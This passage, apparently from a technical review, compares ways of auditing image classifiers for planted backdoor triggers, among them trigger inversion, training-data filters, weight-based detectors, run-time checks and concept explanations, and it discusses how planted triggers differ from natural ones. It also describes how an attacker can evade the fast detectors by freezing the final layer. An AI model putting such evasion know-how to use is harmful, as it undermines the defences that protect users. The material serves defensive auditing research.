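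TextCAVs lets an auditor test a long list of concepts with little effort. In Nicolson and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, the list held 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports, and those about tubes and pacemakers ranked at the top without anyone having to single them out. A list of six regions of the hand, by contrast, could not have revealed a hospital tag. The longer list might have missed the tag too, because radiologists have little reason to mention it in a report. An auditor should therefore add phrases unrelated to the subject of the images, such as "logo", "text", "border" and "sticker".

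Programs can also collect concepts from the images themselves. ACE, for example, cuts images into segments, groups similar ones and tests each group with TCAV. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step on images with the hospital tag, the step isolated the tag in only 25% of them, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur. In an ordinary audit, the images wouldn't even contain the tag.

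Feature synthesis needs neither a list nor images of the trigger, and several entrants in the 2024 competition used it to name secret triggers. It also works well with concept tests. If synthesis suggests a fork, the auditor can quickly check this with a concept vector for "fork" before testing photographs. The AI agent that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 automates some of this work, since it has to come up with its own description of a model's quirk.

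But both approaches did poorly on triggers that change how a picture looks rather than add an object to it, so combining them may not help much. TCAV missed the blurred background even when given it as a named concept, and people almost never identified a style trigger from synthesised pictures.

For such effects, it makes sense to skip the explanations and change the pictures directly. An auditor could take 200 varied photographs and apply 100 common effects to each, such as blurs, tints, stripes and textures. That takes 20,000 runs of the model. Each run covers all the target classes at once, but a trojan with a source class would need photographs of that class. Comparing the labels before and after each change gives the spurious score for that effect. In the models that relied on blur, blurring would have moved more than 85% of the images into a single class.

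## Choosing between explanations and other backdoor detectors

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can start with a backdoor detector that needs no concepts. Most detectors search for statistical traces that a planted rule leaves in a model, its training data or its outputs. They rarely identify what the trigger is, such as a fork, but they don't require anyone to look at images, and the fastest can check a model in milliseconds.

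### Finding a class with an unusually small mask

Neural Cleanse, the mask-and-pattern search by Wang and colleagues, detects backdoors by checking whether the mask for any class is much smaller than the rest. It compares the masks using medians because one tiny mask would distort an average.

Let *m*ₖ be the size of the mask for class *k*, and M the median size. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the distances |*m*ₖ − M|. The anomaly index of a class is

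|*m*ₖ − M| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. A very large mask only means that the class is hard to reach. Here is an invented example with seven classes.

| Class | Mask size in pixels | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
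|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Canoe | 58 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Violin | 71 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Tractor | 66 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Bullfrog | 14 | 48 | 8.1 |
| Sundial | 60 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Zebra | 69 | 7 | 1.2 |

The median size is 62 and the MAD is 4, so the denominator is 5.93 and "bullfrog" is a clear outlier. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, "bullfrog" would be only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, because its small mask inflates the standard deviation.

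If the trigger were larger and the bullfrog mask came to 52 pixels, the index would be 1.7 and the model would pass. It would also pass if every class were the target of some trojan, since all the masks would then be small and none would stand out.

A threshold of 2 is too low for ImageNet. If the mask sizes of clean classes are roughly normally distributed, about 2.3% of them will fall more than two standard deviations below the median. That is about 23 false alarms in a clean model with 1,000 classes. The auditor can use a stricter threshold, or rank the classes by the index and examine those at the top.

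### Looking for the poisoned training images

An auditor who has the training data can search it for poisoned images. Activation clustering records the network's late-layer activations for all the images with one label, such as "cicada", and uses them to split the images into two groups. Relabelled pictures of forks may form their own group. A group much smaller than the other is suspicious, but size would be a weak sign in the 2023 network, where forks made up about 40% of the "cicada" images.

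Spectral signatures work with the same activations but give each image a score:

score of image *i* = ((*a*ᵢ − *ā*) · *u*)².

Here *a*ᵢ is the image's activations, *ā* is the average for its label, and *u* is the direction in which the activations vary most. The auditor removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works if the poison causes most of the variation. If cicadas on bark differ more from cicadas in someone's hand than poisoned images do from clean ones, the method removes clean images. The auditor also has to guess how many images to remove.

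Cognitive Distillation examines one image at a time, searching for the smallest part of the image (the "mask") that preserves the model's output. The mask for a real cicada may have to include its wings and body, whereas a smiley-face trigger can produce "bullfrog" almost alone, so an unusually small mask suggests a trigger. Of these three filters, Cognitive Distillation comes closest to an explanation, because the mask also shows which part of the image the output depends on.

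All three produce a set of suspicious images. If the trigger is an everyday object, this is nearly as useful as naming it, since anyone who sees a hundred images of dinner tables labelled "cicada" can guess the trigger without synthesised pictures. The images are less informative if the trigger is faint noise.

### Judging a model by its weights

To build another type of detector, the auditor collects many clean and trojaned models, computes the same statistics for each, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Reese and colleagues describe several kinds of statistics, including the average and largest weight in each layer and the eigenvalues of the weight matrices.

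The simplest version takes the weights themselves as input. It normalises them, subtracts those of a reference model, sorts them and fits a linear classifier. Sorting is necessary because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks that behave identically can have their weights in different orders.

How well weight analysis works depends on where the suspect model came from. If someone fine-tuned a public model to plant the trojan, most weights will have changed only a little, and an auditor can subtract the original and inspect the difference. This comparison is less useful for models trained from scratch, because two such networks differ in almost all their weights. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis suited fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch. The network in the 2023 benchmark was fine-tuned, so weight analysis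 would be a natural method to try on it.

A network much larger than its task requires has many weights it hardly needs, and a trojan can be hidden among them.

Two detectors from May 2026 look only at the end of the network. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, introduced HTell, which skips the image altogether. It feeds random numbers into the head, the last part of the network that turns features into class scores, and averages the resulting probabilities:

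*r*ₖ = (1/N) Σₙ *p*ₖ(*h*ₙ),

where *h*ₙ is the *n*th set of random numbers and *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*. The idea is that planting a trojan enlarges the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so random points land there more often. If the largest *r*ₖ exceeds a threshold, HTell reports a trojan and names *k* as the target. (For one architecture, it uses a slightly different average that gives more weight to high probabilities.)

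*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DFBScanner, which looks for trojans without running the network. For each class, it computes up to 62 statistics from the weights and offsets in the final layer, such as the average weight and how far that average is from those of other classes. It reports a trojan if the pattern of scores differs too much from the average for clean models, and the class with the highest score is the suspected target.

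### Checking pictures as they arrive

Some methods don't judge the model but check each picture that someone submits to it. STRIP overlays the incoming picture on a series of clean ones and looks at the model's answers. Blending an ordinary picture with others should make the answers vary. A strong trigger will keep forcing the same class, so the entropy of the answers will be low:

H = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

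If the model divides its confidence equally among four classes, H is 2 bits. If it gives "bullfrog" 97% and one other class 3%, H is about 0.2 bits.

SCALE-UP instead multiplies all the pixel values by several factors, capping them at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. The label tends to be more stable for triggered pictures than for clean ones. SCALE-UP needs only the model's predictions, so it also works without access to the weights.

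Both assume that the trigger overpowers everything else in the picture. The smiley-face patch fits that assumption, but the fork is much less reliable and may well lose its effect in most of STRIP's blends. Blending may also disable the green star by obscuring the wallet it depends on.

### What each method needs and what it gives

The next table compares these detectors with the explanation tools. The trigger types listed for each method are the ones it is most likely to detect, though it may still miss them.

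| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Person needed? | Most suitable triggers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion with an outlier test | Weights and usually clean images | A search for every class, from minutes to days | No | Small patches that work on any image | Verdict, target class and a pixel pattern |
| Filters on training data | Training data and a model trained on it | One pass over the data, or a search per image, plus any retraining | Only to interpret the images | Triggers whose images differ clearly from others with the same label | Suspicious images, which also reveal the target class |
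| Weight analysis and HTell | Access to the model, plus example models to set it up | Milliseconds per model for the fastest, after the setup | No | Trojans like those in the example models | Verdict, sometimes a target class |
| Run-time checks | Incoming pictures and the model's answers | Several extra runs per picture | No | Strong triggers that overpower the rest of the picture | A warning about one picture |
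| TextCAVs | Weights, ordinary images and CLIP, ideally a clean reference | Training two maps, then seconds for thousands of phrases | Yes | Objects with obvious names | Ranked names for each class |
| Feature synthesis | Weights, often an image generator | A search for every class | Yes | Visible objects and patches | Pictures from which a person names the trigger |
| SNAFUE | Weights, an image generator and a large photo collection | Synthesis and screening for every class | Yes | Objects that appear in the collection | Photographs from which a person names the trigger |
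| Saliency maps | An image that already contains the trigger, often also the weights | Seconds to minutes per image | Yes | Triggers in one place in the picture | A location |

None of the explanation tools gives a yes-or-no answer by itself. A user can get one from TextCAVs by setting a threshold for its top score, but they would first need to run TextCAVs on a set of clean models to learn how high that score normally goes.

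### What the TrojAI programme tested

TrojAI is the largest organised test discussed here. Its five rounds of trojan detection in image classifiers used about 6,500 models, a third of the programme's total. The evaluators divided these models into a public training set and two hidden sets. Each team submitted a program, which NIST ran on the hidden models without an internet connection. Teams could submit again after roughly 12 hours, so they could gradually tune their detectors to the hidden test models. The second hidden set was meant to detect such tuning.

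Reese and colleagues explain that the programme excluded human inspection because the aim was automated detection. A tool that needs a person to recognise a fork was therefore outside its scope.

The triggers were also unlike most of those in the 2023 benchmark. The early rounds used artificial scenes, such as a traffic sign in front of a photographed street, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Other triggers were filters, such as sepia, that changed the colours of the whole picture. Some patches worked only in a certain position or colour, and one model could contain up to four triggers. These tests are good for checking whether a detector can handle different rules, but learning that a trigger is a polygon is less useful to an engineer than learning that it is a fork.

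Each detector had to output the probability that a model had a trojan. The evaluators first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a clean model, a probability of 0.9 incurred a penalty of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, while 0.999 incurred 6.9, although both verdicts were equally wrong. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid these penalties. The programme eventually switched to the AUC, which depends only on how often trojaned models score higher than clean ones. The AUC is a fairer measure of how well a detector separates the two groups, but an auditor can't use it to decide where to put the threshold.

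Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis was faster but became much less effective on large, complex networks. Their judgement doesn't show which method is best for an ImageNet classifier, because it also covers language models and other systems, and they found that moving a detector from one field to another took significant work.

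### A good result on one dataset may not carry over

How well a method appears to work depends on what the test measures, as two earlier efforts show. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, had separate tracks for deciding whether a network had a trojan (scored by AUC), for identifying its target class and reconstructing the trigger, and for planting trojans that detectors would miss. BackdoorBench, a software collection from the same year, mainly compares defences by the model's accuracy and the attack success rate after the defence is applied, so a method can do well on it by repairing a model without identifying the trigger.

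In a 2025 review of 183 papers, Abad and colleagues examined how researchers evaluate defences. Researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence and tries to evade it, and around 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

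The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with around 15 defences, five attacks and four network architectures, poisoning from 0.5% to 20% of the training data. On ImageNet, only MetaSift worked well. It picks out clean training images before training starts, and it reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping accuracy at roughly 66 to 80%. All the other defences either left the attack working or ruined the classifier. But MetaSift needs the training data, so it can't help with a downloaded model. It also did badly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where average accuracy fell to about 12%.

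Two of the methods described above did poorly on CIFAR-100 as well. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded, averaged over the attacks and architectures.

| Share of training data poisoned | After spectral signatures | After SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41% | 49% |
| 1% | 64% | 62% |
| 5% | 80% | 78% |
| 20% | 95% | 84% |

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably made some perform worse than they could have. Default settings are reasonable for judging what results an auditor would get, since an auditor facing an unknown trojan has no correct answer to tune against. Chance also affected the results, as the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences across ten repetitions of one experiment.

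A separate test applied Neural Cleanse and two other inversion methods to ten poisoned models. The methods could detect successful patch attacks but not Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The test used only MNIST and CIFAR-100, so it doesn't show how well Neural Cleanse would work on a model with 1,000 classes.

### Very fast detectors with very good scores

The results for HTell and DFBScanner look much better. The next table gives the share of trojaned models each detector caught, followed by the share of clean models it wrongly flagged. A trojaned model counted as caught only if the detector also named the right target class.

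| Dataset | Classes | Neural Cleanse | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 53%, 18% | 97%, 3% | 90%, 7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 54%, 13% | 99%, 2% | 98%, 1% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 61% or 70%, 16% | 99%, 2% | 98%, 7% |

Across all four datasets, HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking 12.69 milliseconds per model. DFBScanner detected 97.22% of 4,320 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 4.19% of 382 clean ones, taking about one millisecond per model. Neural Cleanse took more than 24 hours for a model with 200 classes.

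The comparison is a little unfair to Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues designed for patches, because many of the attacks used blends, distortions or other changes to the whole image. Its figures also come from smaller samples, and the two papers give different detection rates for TinyImageNet. The papers share a lead author, Yinbo Yu, and much of their design, so they don't independently confirm each other.

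Both detectors were also set up using many models already known to be clean or trojaned, which an auditor may not have. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 trojaned models to set up HTell, and chose its settings separately for each architecture. DFBScanner's setup used 160 clean and 864 trojaned models. This may partly explain why final-layer statistics did so well here, while weight analysis struggled on large models in TrojAI. Later TrojAI rounds sometimes gave teams only one clean and one trojaned example.

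An auditor without such a collection could still compare models with one another. In a test with no separate models for setup, Yu and colleagues mixed a few trojaned models into a larger set of clean ones and used DFBScanner to look for outliers. With three trojaned models for each combination of dataset and architecture, it found 51 of the 54 with no false alarms. This approach could suit a website that hosts thousands of similar models, but not someone with a single unusual model.

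It's hard to predict how either detector would do on the 2023 benchmark. Most of the trojaned models they were tested on had 10% of their training data poisoned, about 300 times the rate Casper and colleagues used for a patch. But the difference is smaller within the target class. On CIFAR-10, a 10% rate adds about as many poisoned images to the target class as it has real ones. On ImageNet, poisoned images still make up about a quarter of the "bullfrog" class at the much lower rate. HTell caught all 48 trojaned networks at 10% poisoning and 43 of 48 at 1%.

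The trojans triggered by everyday objects are a bigger uncertainty. The attacks in these tests worked very reliably, whereas a fork makes the classifier output "cicada" less than a third of the time. Neither benchmark included relabelled photographs of ordinary objects, or a trojan with a single source class, such as the green star on wallets.

An attacker who knows about these detectors can also evade them. The attacker trains a clean model, then freezes its final part and plants the trojan in the earlier layers. This attack cut HTell's detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, and DFBScanner's to 11.7% and 2.5%. Feeding the random numbers into an earlier layer raised HTell's rates to 92.1% and 89.3%, but Yu and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rate for this version.

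TextCAVs may be harder to evade in this way. If the final layer stays clean, the earlier layers have to turn a picture of a fork into activations that the final layer classifies as a cicada. The map from CLIP's space is trained on the suspect model's own activations, so it may pick up the change, though this is an expectation rather than a test result.

### Comparing the two kinds of tool

None of the evaluations described here compared the two kinds of tool directly, by running both on the same clean and trojaned ImageNet models and recording how often each gave the right verdict, target class and trigger. Abad and colleagues used ImageNet but included no concept-based explanations, and the largest dataset used to test HTell and DFBScanner was TinyImageNet. Denain and Steinhardt used visualisations to pick out trojaned ImageNet models, but compared the visualisation methods only with each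 other.

The closest comparison is TABOR, a trigger-inversion method that Casper and colleagues tested alongside explanation tools on the same ImageNet network in their 2023 survey. People identified the trigger from TABOR's pictures only 18% of the time, which is a good reason not to rely on it for naming triggers. But the survey measured whether people could recognize the trigger in the pictures, so the low score is weak evidence of how well inversion detects trojans. A patch that looks like noise could still correctly indicate a trojan if it is much smaller for "bullfrog" than for any other class, and the survey didn't test for that.

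The scores from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly either. HTell's 99% is a share of models, while RFLA-Perturb's 47% is the share of people who picked the right trigger after being given the right class, so the scores don't show that HTell is twice as good.

Automatic detectors are clearly better when there are many models to check, because nobody can inspect pictures for every class of every model. They are also better for triggers that people can't see. The tests of HTell included slight distortions and colour changes meant to be imperceptible, which no explanation can usefully name. A detector that ignores the trigger's appearance also seems better for styles, which people can see but almost never identified in the survey.

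Explanations are more useful when someone has to repair a model or check whether another model has the same problem. Knowing that a model has a trojan and that its target is class 317 is enough to reject a download, but an engineer also needs to know what the trigger is to find the mislabelled images or test another model for it.

Knowing the trigger also makes it possible to check the repair. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

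fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × (accuracy after / accuracy before),

where ASR is the attack success rate. Suppose that retraining reduces the fork's success rate from 30.8% to 3% and the model's accuracy from 73% to 71%. The fidelity is then 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.88. An engineer who doesn't know the trigger can measure the accuracy but not the success rate. This matters because, as Reese and colleagues report, repairs can leave part of a trojan behind.

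### Screening first and explaining afterwards

The two approaches work well in sequence. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 image classifiers and 100 of them have trojans. If HTell performed as well as in its published tests, it would check them all in about two minutes and flag 99 of the trojaned models and 209 clean ones. Only about a third of the 308 flagged models would have a trojan. Rejecting all of them might be acceptable to the website, but not to the developers of the clean models.

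HTell also identifies one suspected target class for each model it flags. An auditor who checks ten synthesised pictures for each of these classes would look at 3,080 pictures, fewer than the 10,000 needed to cover every class of a single ImageNet model. Using explanations only to check what a detector has flagged therefore removes most of the human work.

For one suspicious model, the process would look something like this.

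1. Run a fast detector, preferably two that look at different parts of the network. An attacker who freezes the final layer may evade HTell and DFBScanner at the same time, so running both adds little protection against that trick.
2. Take the few highest-ranking classes, not only the first. If the detector gives no target class, run trigger inversion on every class and rank them by mask size. Where a source class is possible, repeat the search with photographs of one class at a time for the most likely pairs.
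3. Use TextCAVs and feature synthesis on those classes to get candidate names.
4. Test the candidates on new photographs, with a clean reference model for comparison. If inversion has produced a pattern but nobody can name it, a method such as EX-RAY can help to check whether it reflects only an ordinary difference between two classes.

If the detector flags a model and the explanations find nothing, the auditor shouldn't clear the model, because the trigger may be a style or too faint to see. If the detector finds nothing, whether to run TextCAVs anyway depends on what is at stake. It makes sense for a model that will classify traffic signs, because the extra computation is small and the published tests of HTell didn't include everyday triggers with low success rates.

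Saliency maps need an image that contains the trigger, which engineers normally lack but run-time checks can supply. If STRIP flags a submitted photograph, an engineer can use occlusion or LIME to find the part that affects the prediction, cut it out and paste it into other pictures. This helps only after the model is in use and someone has tried the trigger, but it lets the engineer work from the attacker's own example.

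## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary learned feature

Suppose an auditor has confirmed on new photographs that forks make a classifier predict "cicada". The auditor has found a fault but hasn't shown that anyone planted it, because clean classifiers also learn links between objects and classes. ImageNet networks tend to associate forks with food, and Dreyer and colleagues found one that associated palm trees with oxen. A link between forks and cicadas looks more suspicious because it makes no sense, but training can produce strange links without an attacker.

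### Triggers in classifiers that nobody tampered with

Some natural triggers are part of the target class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tennis ball, which can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball" when added to a picture of something else. It also cites earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures made a classifier more likely to answer "deer". These mistakes are easy to understand because the edited picture does contain a tennis ball or antlers, and the classifier can give only one answer.

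Other natural triggers are patterns of pixels rather than objects that someone could photograph, because researchers found them with an optimisation much like trigger inversion. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues used this method to search 56 models trained on clean data, 40 of them image classifiers, and found 315 triggers. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture moved 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images into a single class. The smiley face in the 2023 benchmark is about nine times as large and works about as often.

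Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by four properties: the model is accurate on ordinary images, the trigger produces the target class, the same trigger works on most images, and a person can still recognise what the picture shows. None of these properties depends on how the vulnerability arose, so a high success rate or a small trigger isn't enough to show that someone planted the vulnerability.

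Everyday objects may be less likely to become triggers for unrelated classes by accident. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for potential triggers in ImageNet and Open Images, two large photograph collections. They built a graph linking objects that appeared in the same photographs and picked well-connected ones, such as jeans, wheels and chairs. These objects became triggers only after the researchers relabelled the photographs. In classifiers with about ten classes, an object produced the chosen target class 0% of the time with correct labels and 68% of the time after relabelling.

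That experiment suggests that a strong link from an object to an arbitrary class is unusual in a clean model, so the fork is worth investigating as possible tampering. But the experiment used only a few target classes, and it doesn't rule out that a clean model could link an object to the things it usually appears with.

### The case that tampering is undetectable without assumptions

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can separate planted triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many defences treat poisoned images as outliers. Outlier detection works in classical statistics because the analyst knows roughly what clean data look like, for example that they follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

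Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Someone who innocently collected photographs of cats in hats could end up with the same dataset and the same classifier, so no test based only on the data could determine whether the hats were planted as a trigger.

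This argument rests on examples, not a proof, and is strongest for attacks that leave the labels correct. In the fork trojan, anyone who knows what a cicada looks like can see that hundreds of the "cicada" labels are false. But that knowledge is an assumption about what clean data should contain. Concept-based explanations let people apply such knowledge, because the name "fork" is enough for them to notice that something is odd.

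Existing detectors also make assumptions. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned images are separable from clean ones in the network's activations, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. An attacker can defeat either kind of detector by choosing a trigger that violates its assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues give the hat as an example of a trigger that can evade limits on size and shape.

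### Assuming that the planted feature is the strongest

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much one more example of a feature changes the model. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on images with the feature when *k* training images contain it, where "output" means how clearly the model favours the given label. The feature's strength is

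*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

If *p* training images contain the trigger, the assumption is that

*s*_trigger(α*p*) ≥ *s*_other(α*p*) + δ

for every other feature that also appears in *p* images. Here α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and δ is some positive margin.

A successful attack must raise *g* from a low value without poisoned images to a high value with all *p* of them, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to pick out the planted one instead. This also limits the method's use in proving tampering, because it finds the strongest feature whether or not an attacker planted it.

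To estimate strength without knowing the feature, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. From the results they estimated a weight for every pair of images, which says how much including one in the training set raises the output on the other. For any group of images G, the strength of whatever they share is then approximately

average over images in G of (mean weight from images in G − mean weight from images outside G).

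Images of dinner tables labelled "cicada" should form a group with a high value, because each one helps the network learn the false label of the others. A search program looks for groups with high values, starting from 1,000 random groups for each of several group sizes. Images that keep appearing in the results get high scores. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and trained a new network on the rest.

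The removal was tested on eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. Before the removal, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images containing the trigger. Afterwards they classified 83% to 85% correctly, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight tests but classified only 71% correctly in one. It assumes that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones.

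In one test with 5% poisoning, the assumption about strength failed at first. Each random half of the data still contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The estimates barely separated poisoned images from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. But the researchers could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, and an auditor wouldn't have that information.

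Most auditors also could not train 100,000 networks on ImageNet, and the method needs the training data. The fork might not satisfy the assumption anyway, since it works on fewer than a third of images and many natural features may be stronger.

### Checking whether a trigger belongs to the target class

An auditor with only the model and some clean images can use another test, which Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *EX-RAY*. In their example, a small patch resembling a junco's eye and beak makes a clean ImageNet network label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. A detector that looks for small triggers would flag the patch, but Liu and colleagues regard it as natural because it shows only what normally distinguishes the two birds.

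EX-RAY makes this comparison inside the network. Take a late layer, and let *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ be its activations for a source-class image and a target-class image. The program looks for a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature in the layer, such that swapping the masked features also swaps the answers:

*h*((1 − M) · *a*ₛ + M · *a*ₜ) = target class,

*h*((1 − M) · *a*ₜ + M · *a*ₛ) = source class,

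where *h* is the rest of the network. Among all masks that do this, it seeks the smallest. Both conditions are necessary because a picture can change class when its original features become weaker, even if it gains nothing from the target class.

The program computes one mask, M₁, from clean images of the two classes. It computes another, M₂, from source-class images with and without the suspected trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

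Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. The following invented example compares two triggers that make a network label dogs as cicadas. Real features rarely have such tidy names.

| Feature | M₁, dogs and cicadas | M₂, patch showing wings | M₂, fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Segmented body | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fur | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Prongs | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
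| Shiny metal | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Overlap with M₁ | | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Overlap divided by the smaller total | | 1.0 | 0.1 |

EX-RAY classes the wings as a natural feature, but not the fork. The optimisation can find different masks for the same classes, so EX-RAY also swaps the masks. If the swaps still produce the intended answers more than 80% of the time, it classes the trigger as natural even when the overlap is small.

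Liu and colleagues added this test to ABS, a scanner that uses trigger inversion. The table shows how many models the scanner flagged with and without EX-RAY.

| Models and triggers | Trojaned, ABS alone | Trojaned, with EX-RAY | Clean, ABS alone | Clean, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
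| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| TrojAI round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

The test cut false alarms by 78 to 100%, but it also made the scanner miss up to 30% of the trojaned models it had caught before. ABS was deliberately set to search for large triggers, which produces many false alarms, so a more cautious scanner would probably gain less. The test also helped when the trigger was a mixture of ordinary objects. With 20 clean models and five trojaned ones, it cut false alarms from 20 to four, and the scanner still caught all five trojans.

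EX-RAY can fail when a planted trigger resembles a feature that normally distinguishes the source class from the target class. In one trojaned model, the trigger was a red polygon, and a strong difference between the two classes was their border color, red for one and white for the other, so EX-RAY wrongly treated the trigger as natural. EX-RAY can also fail when two classes are nearly identical, because almost any small change may turn one into the other without resembling either.

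EX-RAY gets around the problem of the cats in hats by using clean images that the attacker didn't control. If the auditor's pictures of cats contain no hats, a hat should count as foreign to the class. But it would be just as foreign if the developer had innocently trained on cats in hats. EX-RAY can therefore show that a classifier responds to something missing from the auditor's pictures of the target class, but not that anyone intended it to.

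### A trigger that works may not be the planted one

Even when a model has a trojan, the auditor may find a different trigger from the attacker's. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, made a trojaned classifier less sensitive to noise and then synthesised images that fooled it. These images had conspicuous patches of colour. A person cut out a suspicious patch, or copied its colour onto a plain square, and pasted the result into other pictures.

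On all six ImageNet classifiers tested, each with two or five classes, this method produced a patch that worked better than the planted trigger. In one five-class model, for example, the patch succeeded 89.2% of the time and the planted trigger 72.6%, although the two looked very different. Patches cropped at random succeeded only 8 to 20% of the time.

It is risky to assume that a recovered trigger is the one the attacker planted. If an auditor recovers an orange square and the supplier's training data contain no orange squares, the supplier may still have planted a trojan. A repair that removes the effect of the orange square may leave the original trigger working.

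Sun and colleagues also tested whether such patches can reveal that a model has a trojan. Five people used the method to judge 50 classifiers from TrojAI's practice round, after seeing ten examples with the correct answers, and were right 89% of the time. Five others who used saliency maps were right 52% of the time. The patches people made with the method succeeded 97% of the time on trojaned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones.

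That seems to conflict with the powerful triggers that Tao and colleagues found in clean models. The difference is probably that Tao and colleagues optimised each trigger over at least 100 images, whereas Sun and colleagues cut theirs out of single images by hand. A trigger that turns up after a crude search is therefore more suspicious than one that takes heavy optimisation to find. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies used different models and Sun and colleagues tested only patch triggers.

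### Finding faults and proving tampering

In an audit meant to find faults, a natural trigger matters as much as a planted one. A car that misreads a stop sign because of a yellow sticker is equally dangerous whether an attacker or an accident in the training data caused the error. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker with access to a clean model can look for natural triggers and exploit them without poisoning anything.

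Liu and colleagues are more forgiving, arguing that nobody should blame a developer if a junco's beak causes a model to classify a hummingbird as a junco, since any model that separates the two birds may have this weakness. That seems reasonable for similar classes. When a natural trigger links classes that don't look alike, Liu and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too many examples of some feature, which the developer can fix.

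Whether a trigger was planted or learned naturally can also affect how easily it can be removed. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five trojaned CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers they had found. The smallest trigger that still worked grew from 19 to 97 pixels on average in the trojaned models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0. Ten models provide only weak evidence that natural triggers are harder to remove, but the result makes sense because the network also uses the features behind them to classify ordinary pictures.

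Proving tampering requires evidence from outside the suspect model, most directly the training data. Several hundred pictures of dinner tables labelled "cicada" are very hard to explain as honest mistakes, especially if those without forks have the right labels. For a public dataset such as ImageNet, an auditor can compare the supplier's copy with the original, file by file, which would also expose the hats pasted onto correctly labelled cats. The comparison doesn't show who made the changes, and a dishonest supplier could hand over a clean copy. Retraining the model on that copy and testing the fork again would help reveal the substitution.

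Without the training data, the best alternative is to test the fork on several clean reference models, because natural triggers can differ between models. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three clean CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked on over 70% of images, but one kind worked on only about half of them in some models. A trigger that fails on one reference model could therefore still be natural. If it fails on all of them, the suspect model probably had different training data or a different training procedure, though the difference could be an innocent labelling error.

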